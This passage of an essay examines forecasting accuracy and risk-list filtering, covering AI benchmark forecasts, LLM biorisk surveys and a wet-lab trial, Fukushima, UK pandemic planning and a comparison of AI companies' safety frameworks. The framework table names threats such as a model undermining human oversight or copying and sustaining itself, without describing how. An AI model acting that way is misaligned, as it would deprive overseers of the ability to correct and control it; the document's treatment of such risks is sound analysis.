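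The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated how well AI would do on four tests. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text. The fourth test was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that the institute reports for the results AI achieved.

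| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about one in 500. But the results were closely related, because better general-purpose language models do better on all these tests. If the four always came together, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The forecasts in the table are therefore closer to one large error about the pace of AI than to four separate errors.

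*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark results between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and the actual score fell in the far upper tail of their forecasts.

### Why predicting no change did well

Overall, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts. Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public was far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

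Yet individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

In a small set of questions about rare events, usually none of the events happens. A forecaster who correctly said 1% then scores slightly worse than a rule that ignores rare events.

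The no-change rule would have predicted no progress on the AI tests, so its good average is weak evidence about how to forecast a fast-changing subject. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts helped more, improving accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. The institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

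The institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose views on long-term catastrophes to trust. But the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the people who expect a catastrophe nor those who dismiss one were shown to be more accurate.

A real link could still exist. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about events that almost everyone expected not to happen, give a noisy measure of individual skill, and noise moves a correlation toward zero. The accuracy scores also combine subjects, so a participant who was right about AI and wrong about the cost of hydrogen could get an average score, although the AI forecasts seem more relevant to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

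### Technologies that disappointed

By contrast, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much, and the median expert 60 times.

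Forecasters therefore shouldn't raise all their low probabilities of technological change, because a surprise can also be that very little happens. In 2022, a question about whether carbon capture would remain below 0.02 million tonnes might have seemed absurdly pessimistic, and a curator who shared the median view might have rejected it.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated what AI can do in biology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which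 covers diagnosing failed laboratory experiments.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect an AI model to match a top team of virologists until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to compare models with five such teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best of them by April 2025.

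Respondents were clearly wrong about the timing, but they may not have considered such an early result very unlikely. Someone whose median date is 2032 could still give a 20% chance to 2025. The published summaries give the dates respondents expected, but not the probability they assigned to a result this early.

An error about timing can still make an estimate of a rare catastrophe too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will pass the virology test in time to matter. She puts the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't, so her overall estimate is about 0.3%. When a model passes, her estimate should rise fivefold to 1.5%, even if she has learned nothing else about epidemics.

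A later survey did not show such a rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition was slightly broader, also covering outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Estimates varied widely, with a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. The respondents were not the same people as in the earlier survey, and some may not have heard about o3 or may have thought the test unimportant. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will raise their estimates when a condition they once called dangerous is met.

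Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the result of a laboratory trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in cells. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet, while the rest could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. The table shows the share who completed all three tasks.

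| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

There were about five successes in the first group and four in the second. The 27% forecast for success with language models was far too high, since a true rate of 27% would produce so few successes only about one time in a million. The 12% forecast for the first group may have been reasonable, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

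A model can evidently answer questions about failed experiments as well as expert virologists can without helping novices much in the lab. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. After learning the result, the median respondent expected novices using language models to have a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

The superforecasters came closest in this trial, although they had been furthest off on the four AI tests in the XPT. Both times they expected less of AI than the experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate in the XPT but more accurate in this trial, where AI fell short of expectations. The trial is therefore weak evidence that they are better judges of AI, and the samples were small. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order in more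 than 75% of cases.

Sixty-five of the respondents estimated the outbreak risk again three months later, once they knew the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An outcome measurable within months can therefore influence opinions about a catastrophe, but it can't show which median was closer to the truth.

### A mathematical prize and a two-year rule

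Forecasters can also be badly surprised by an event and still receive a good score because of how the organisers resolve the question. LEAP, the panel behind the catastrophe forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, is an example. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who answer a new survey each month and explain their forecasts in writing. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers.

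In August and September 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of doing so by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less.

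AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems less than a year after the survey closed. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's timeline, in which AI agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the company launched the first one. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

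Few people had expected this so soon. In November 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the probability at 38%. The median dates on related Metaculus questions were then September 2031 for the next solution and December 2059 for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

LEAP's question for 2027 can still resolve "no". Murphy and colleagues require, for a "yes", credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial AI help, found a solution. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute will consider a solution only after an approved outlet has published it, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes solution on the day OpenAI announced it, the institute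 could not have considered it before September 2028.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, had noticed that the 2027 question could resolve "yes" only if someone published a solution before the end of 2025, as he explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He put the chance of a "yes" at 2%, and was pleased to find a rule that let him "extremize in a way that will reflect well on my Brier score". He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, so he did not think the mathematics was beyond AI.

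The outcome depends on what counts as a report by the Clay Institute. On September 11, 2026, the institute described the Navier–Stokes problem as "apparently" settled, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. The question could resolve "yes" if LEAP's organisers accept that statement as a credible report, but it will resolve "no" if they wait for the institute's formal decision, as Mayland assumed. In late November 2026, the institute still listed both Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis as "active" rather than solved.

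| Forecast for 2027 | Brier score if "no" | Brier score if "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If the question resolves "no", Mayland and anyone else who said 2% will get the best score, whatever their reasons, while someone who correctly foresaw that AI would solve a problem in 2026 but overlooked the rules will get the worst.

LEAP's participants had very different reasons for low forecasts. Many pointed to the two-year rule. Others argued that language models can't develop new concepts or do creative mathematics, and one expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. This second argument has since proved wrong, but if the question resolved "no", forecasts based on it would score as well as those based on the two-year rule. Fifteen months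 after that remark, the institute's president, Martin Bridson, called this an exciting time for mathematics, as Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) reports.

The question for 2030 could also resolve "no". After the two-year wait, the Clay Institute decides whether a solution deserves detailed consideration and, if so, appoints a committee of at least three people with no fixed deadline. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the prize in 2010. At that pace, it would recognise the Navier–Stokes solution in about 2033.

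A calibration curve can fail to show a surprising development even when nobody has removed the question. Mayland's 2% was a good forecast of the Clay Institute's administrative process, but an analyst who reads it as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability will mistakenly think the low probability was right.

### Surprises that arrive early

Analysts create the opposite problem when they count surprises too soon, as with the 35 Metaculus events that happened before their deadlines. Lehmann calls this surprisingly-early bias.

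In 2008, the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7. The Ridgecrest earthquakes struck that area in 2019, with magnitudes up to 7.1. Nobody can count the other areas with similar forecasts as "no" until the forecast period ends in 2038, so it is too early to judge the forecasts by this apparent miss.

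Lehmann suggests that an analyst who can't wait 30 years for the forecasts to settle might assume the same risk every year. A 10% chance over 30 years then becomes about 3.8% over the first eleven. If the forecasts were exactly right, about four of every 100 areas given that 10% chance should have had a large earthquake by 2019. Someone who looked only at settled forecasts would see just those four areas and conclude that the agency had badly underestimated the danger.

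The olympiad result in the XPT has the same weakness. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, and the question entered the accuracy report because AI succeeded early. If AI had failed in July 2025, the question would have stayed open and not been among the 38. If the tournament had contained 40 such open-ended questions, each with a 2.3% chance of resolving by mid-2025, about one should have resolved by then.

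This is a reason to give the olympiad less weight in any count of how often unlikely events happen. It doesn't make 2.3% a good forecast, and it doesn't explain the other AI results. A question about the best score on a fixed date resolves whether the score is high or low, so the bias doesn't affect it.

The bias can also hide forecasters' exaggeration of a risk, because counting the early events raises the observed frequency towards their inflated forecasts. Lehmann's remedy, like that of Paleka and colleagues, is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, as Metaculus does in its public track record. Asking for a separate probability for each year would be better still, because analysts could then check the forecasts at any time without favouring early events.

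### Whether a filter would have removed these questions

The organisers asked all these questions, so no plausibility filter hid any of the misses. The misses are evidence about filters only if curators judge unlikely events in much the same way as forecasters do.

The XPT figures give some idea of what would happen in that case. Suppose curators had turned each of the four AI results into a yes-or-no question and removed any that the superforecasters gave less than 10%, the lower limit in IARPA's tournaments. They would have removed the olympiad, MMLU and MATH, and kept only QuALITY. The superforecasters' average probability for the AI results would have risen from 9.7% to 20.1%, and they would have looked much less surprised. If the curators had used the experts' figures instead, they would have removed only the olympiad, and the superforecasters' average would have been 12.2%.

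In this example, the filter hides most of the superforecasters' error. But the example uses four results already known to have been surprises. The same limit would also have removed questions about unlikely events that did not happen, and the published summary does not include how many there were. The effect on the whole calibration curve could therefore be much smaller, or in the opposite direction.

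The XPT probably avoided this problem because its organisers asked for dates and scores. An organiser can ask when AI will win gold without deciding whether 2025 is a plausible answer, but has to decide that before asking whether AI will win gold by July 2025.

These events also differ from the scenarios curators find absurd. AI models had been improving for years, and in January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. No comparable trend or announcement points to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Forecasters' errors about AI progress show that skilled people can assign low probabilities to events that are about to happen, but they can't show how often dismissed catastrophes occur.

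The XPT will produce more evidence in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he affirms this in 2027, analysts who follow Lehmann's rule will still have to wait until 2030 to count it.

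## Hazards left off the list: experiments, Fukushima and COVID-19

In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments on whether people notice when a list of possible failures is incomplete. The same question applies to forecasters who work from a filtered list, because they may never think about the scenarios its curators removed.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiments in *Facts vs. Fears*. College students looked at a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that would not start. One group saw the full diagram, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams that were each missing three of the six main branches. Everyone estimated how many of every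 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything.

Students who noticed the gaps should have moved the probability of the missing branches to "all other problems". Those who ignored the gaps would have scaled up the remaining figures to total 100%. The table compares both possibilities with what people did.

| Who took part, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" if they ignored the gap | "Other" as they judged it | "Other" if they adjusted fully |
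|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the top row did little better than if they had ignored the gap. They assigned most of the missing probability to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

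The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "other", while students with the same pruned diagram moved 16%. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still gave "other" less than half of what it should have had. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust fully.

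The "full adjustment" figures come from the estimates of people who saw the whole diagram, not from repair records. The experiments therefore show that people's answers depended on the diagram, but not which answers were most accurate.

A follow-up study found that people who saw a pruned diagram also judged starting failures of all kinds less likely. Someone who reads a risk list with half the dangers missing may therefore underestimate both the missing dangers and the total danger.

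The earlier formula for how deletions move a calibration curve assumes that a forecaster gives the same probability to a question whether or not the curators delete others. But if curators remove some of the answers to a multiple-choice question, forecasters may raise their probabilities for the rest. If batteries caused 26% of starting failures, the students who said 43% would look badly calibrated partly because of how the researchers drew the diagram. Separate yes-or-no questions should be less vulnerable to this effect, because their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%.

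Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which causes belong under "other" (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). Credibility is a particular worry for official lists, because a respected institution's name could make readers less likely to look for gaps.

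People also list dangers from memory, which has its own gaps. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. Their average estimate was 736 for floods, which killed 205, and 1,476 for diabetes, which killed 38,950. Researchers found a similar skew in a year of coverage by two newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. The coverage may cause the misjudgements, or editors may be responding to what readers find interesting. Either way, a list of questions generated from news articles, like FutureSearch's, is likely to have the same gaps.

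### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

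Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Tversky and Koehler use "unpacking" to mean naming the possibilities within a broad description, which usually increases its support. Suppose someone is judging what will cause the next pandemic, and influenza has a support of 3 while "something else" has a support of 1. She gives "something else" a 25% chance. If the question instead lists a coronavirus, an engineered virus and a virus from bats, each with a support of 1, the three together get 3/6, or 50%, even though she has learned nothing new about pandemics.

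Doctors also give illnesses less probability when a list doesn't name them. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. With the short list, "none of the above" got an average of 50%. With the long list, the same illnesses were split between the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", and got 69% in total. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

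The diagnoses listed for a doctor can also affect treatment. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% said yes, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

Naming a possibility can also lead people to overestimate its probability. In a further experiment, 52 doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility without overlapping, so the four average estimates should have added up to about 100%. They added up to 164%, and all four were higher than estimates based on published medical statistics. Restoring a deleted question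 to a tournament could therefore lead forecasters who had barely considered the event to overestimate its probability.

Slovic and colleagues describe how leading researchers in recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms, publicly raised the remote possibility that new organisms could escape. The researchers soon regretted it, because discussing the danger made it seem more likely, whatever the evidence indicated. This effect gives curators a reason to leave out far-fetched dangers.

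Not every test has supported the theory. It implies that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and Redelmeier and colleagues found this when they asked medical students about the heart attack patient. One group gave him a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and another gave him a 21% chance of dying. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100% for such pairs. In a 1996 master's thesis, Leblanc found that suggesting other diagnoses to novice diagnosticians did not make them less confident in the first one. Tversky and Koehler themselves found that unpacking has a weaker effect when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, so how a tournament words its questions could matter.

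### The tsunami at Fukushima

Engineers' estimates can be badly overconfident even when nobody has removed scenarios from the list. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the errors were independent, all seven would miss less than 1% of the time.

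The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on the waves that reached a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. In 2002, TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. This method relied heavily on the historical record, which had no large tsunami-producing earthquake along the ocean trench directly off Fukushima.

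In the same year, a government earthquake research body concluded that such an earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench. It put the chance for a given stretch at about 6% over 30 years, or roughly one in 500 each year. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that an earthquake of this kind off Fukushima would produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level.

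TEPCO's managers regarded the result as a trial calculation based on unproven assumptions. They asked the civil engineers' society to study the question and built no new defences in the meantime. On March 7, 2011, TEPCO told the regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate. Four days later, a tsunami about 14 to 15 metres high flooded the plant and disabled most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

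The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent experts to Japan that spring, who concluded that the plant's designers had considered tsunamis but that it had insufficient layers of protection against them. According to Inside Climate News' *Japan Failed to Heed Warnings About Tsunami Risk at Nuclear Plants* (2011), the agency found that TEPCO had ignored warnings from its own scientists. The Japan Times (2015) reported that the IAEA's final report, written with the help of about 180 experts, also criticised the Japanese authorities, who had known about the risk. A news story reposted by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities, adds that the regulator had not required TEPCO to act promptly on the higher estimates. The IAEA partly blamed a belief, reinforced over decades, that the plants' robust design would protect them.

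The hazard had therefore been imagined. The design method acted as a plausibility filter by leaving out an earthquake with no precedent at that spot. The research body's 6% estimate brought the earthquake back into consideration, but TEPCO's managers set it aside again. This makes the tsunami a dismissed event in Aven's sense, although the delay was probably due to the expense of a sea wall as well as doubts about the science.

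The 2008 calculation came close to the tsunami's actual height partly by luck. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and ruptured a much larger area than TEPCO's engineers had modelled. There were some grounds in 2008 for doubting the engineers' assumptions, but those doubts were a weak reason to do nothing. TEPCO could have made its emergency generators and battery rooms watertight without deciding whether a 15-metre wave was likely.

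Nuclear engineers already knew that one event could disable several backups. Slovic and colleagues cite a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

Other reviews of the accident blame TEPCO's culture. International House of Japan (2026) quotes an American association of nuclear operators, which said in 2012 that TEPCO might have coped better if it had encouraged staff to question assumptions. That explanation is plausible but hard to test. TEPCO's engineers did question the assumption about where earthquakes could occur, and their managers decided to wait for another study.

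### The UK's pandemic scenarios

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, the British government rated pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk facing the country. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. The briefing put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and estimated 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case". At 3% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in 15 years is about 37%.

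Officials defined a reasonable worst case as "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". To enter the national risk assessment, a scenario had to reach a minimum likelihood and represent the consequences of similar risks well enough. Two human infectious disease scenarios met these conditions.

| Risk assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new infectious disease |
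|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. That is over a thousand times the number of deaths officials had planned for in 2019 from a new disease, but only about a quarter of the number they had planned for from influenza.

The low worst-case figure of about 200 deaths came from the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2002 and 2003. An expert committee advised in 2013 that an event like SARS was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The Department of Health nevertheless used SARS as the only basis for the scenario.

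The minimum likelihood filtered scenarios by plausibility and may have discouraged officials from writing one for a coronavirus pandemic. But the Inquiry's account points at least as much to the requirement that scenarios be representative. Officials assumed that influenza could represent every kind of pandemic. If that is why they left out a coronavirus pandemic, they considered it redundant rather than implausible, and a search limited to scenarios rejected as implausible would miss it.

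Influenza turned out to be a poor substitute. The influenza scenario left out measures to reduce the spread because officials considered their effect too hard to predict. The scenario for other new diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. So neither scenario required the government to consider contact tracing on the scale of a pandemic.

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have noticed the gap, but they largely copied the UK method. Scotland's 2018 risk assessment essentially replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones. Asking more people to propose hazards is a good way to find overlooked ones only if those people don't all start from the same list.

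The Inquiry found that SARS and a later coronavirus disease, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and it called the lack of such a scenario a "fundamental error". It disagreed with several witnesses and government departments, which had described COVID-19 as a black swan. The possibility of a new coronavirus was well known, but the hazard was rated too low.

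Influenza, by contrast, was at the top of the government's list, with an estimated death toll in the hundreds of thousands, so no filter had hidden it. But the government's plans mainly concerned how to cope with mass illness instead of how to prevent it. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in October 2013 that the risk assessment did too little to guide prevention, and he raised the matter with officials twice in 2014. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer from 2019, "half" agreed that planners had neglected prevention, but also thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else failed.

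Even a hazard on the list may lack a plan. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan, received only interim plans from two public health agencies, and was not convinced that a national plan had ever existed.

The damage from the response to COVID-19 came closest to being an unimagined hazard. The UK economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. In April 2022, a government board noted that the risk assessments still did not fully assess such measures. Patrick Vallance, then chief scientific adviser, had warned in July 2019 that the method did not deal well enough with one risk setting off another, but his warning was general and did not mention lockdowns.

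Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, defended using few scenarios by telling the Inquiry that officials could not reasonably plan for everything and that the secretariat did not have the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. This is a fair argument against an endless list, but a less convincing reason for having no pandemic scenario other than influenza, when two coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks in the previous twenty years.

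The UK government has since changed its method. In 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk and setting priorities mainly by impact and preparedness, because likelihood is hard to assess with confidence. The 2022 assessment included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry welcomed this but considered the work unfinished, and recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios altogether. The government published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025.

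Giving likelihood less weight should make it harder for officials to drop a severe scenario because of a low probability estimate. Some filtering remains, since they still have to decide which of the many conceivable disasters deserve a scenario.

### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Governments can also make big mistakes when they take an unlikely danger seriously. In early 1976, a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratory tests found a swine influenza virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and further tests suggested that about 200 soldiers had caught it. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole US population.

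Vaccinations began in October, but the feared pandemic never came. By mid-December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The government then stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later research put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies more than 400 cases.

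This does not show that the government was wrong to take the threat seriously. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of a severe pandemic was 2%, and that vaccination would have saved 250,000 lives if it had come. The expected benefit would have been 5,000 lives, even though 49 of every 50 such programmes would turn out to be unnecessary. One false alarm is therefore weak evidence against an estimate of 2%.

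The decision to go ahead in October is harder to defend. By then more than six months had passed without an outbreak elsewhere, and the government could have stored the vaccine and waited. Supporters of immediate vaccination feared that influenza would spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people. At Fukushima, by contrast, waiting for another study left the plant exposed. How long it is safe to wait depends on how quickly a danger can arrive and how much early protection costs, so it can't be determined from a hazard's place on a list.

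### Why disasters do not give an error rate

Official inquiries can establish that planners dismissed a particular hazard, but not how often dismissed hazards occur. Inquiries usually start from a disaster and work backwards, which is the same kind of selection that produces the forecaster's dilemma. To get an error rate, researchers would need to start from all the dismissed hazards and count how many happened:

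Error rate of dismissals = dismissed hazards that happened / all dismissed hazards

Suppose two agencies each dismiss hazards they believe have no more than a 0.1% chance of happening in the next ten years. One dismisses 100 hazards and the other 10,000. Two of each agency's dismissed hazards then happen, and inquiries follow. The inquiry reports might read much the same, but 2% of the hazards the first agency dismissed happened, compared with 0.02% for the second.

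If the first agency's estimates had been right and the hazards independent, the chance of two or more of them happening would have been less than 1%. Two disasters are therefore strong evidence that it dismissed hazards too readily. The second agency should have expected up to ten disasters, so two are no evidence that it underestimated the risks.

Nobody has a count of the scenarios that TEPCO or the British government set aside. TEPCO's engineers may have dismissed hundreds of others that never happened, or only a few. A collection of inquiries will also make planners look worse than they are, because when planners take a hazard seriously and prevent the damage, there is usually no disaster to investigate.

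Slovic and colleagues report that engineers typically did not calculate a probability of failure for new dams, although about one in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled. That rate is informative because it includes the dams that held.

A further difficulty for inquiries is that their members know what happened. Fischhoff proposed that learning that an event occurred makes it seem more probable in hindsight. People who had forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union were later asked to recall their forecasts. If they believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

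Documents from before a disaster reduce this problem. TEPCO's engineers calculated the 15.7-metre wave in 2008, and the British expert committee in 2013 warned of larger outbreaks, so neither record depends on anyone's memory. But investigators looked for those documents because the disasters had happened, and equally alarming calculations may remain unexamined in the files because the waves they described never came.

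## Which threats AI safety frameworks admit

The largest AI developers publish their own threat lists in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for finding dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models and responding to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies have published a framework since a 2024 summit in Seoul. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

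The table compares four of these lists. "Listed" means the company has set a capability level or threat scenario that triggers further action. "Under study" means the company names the threat but wants more research first.

| Threat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
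| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | Not listed | Listed | Under study |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed, under loss of control |
| A model undermining human oversight | Under study | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| A model copying and sustaining itself | Under study | Not listed | Not listed | Under study |
| Mass manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Not listed | Listed as exploratory | Not listed |

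The entries come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the April version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting it in August 2026. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, still applies the framework's thresholds.

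OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. Cyberattacks are not among the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic deals with some harms under other policies and can add threats to its regular risk reports, so this omission doesn't mean that it ignores cyberattacks. But anyone who used Anthropic's list as a guide to the whole field would miss a threat that OpenAI considers critical.

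### Pathways and probabilities

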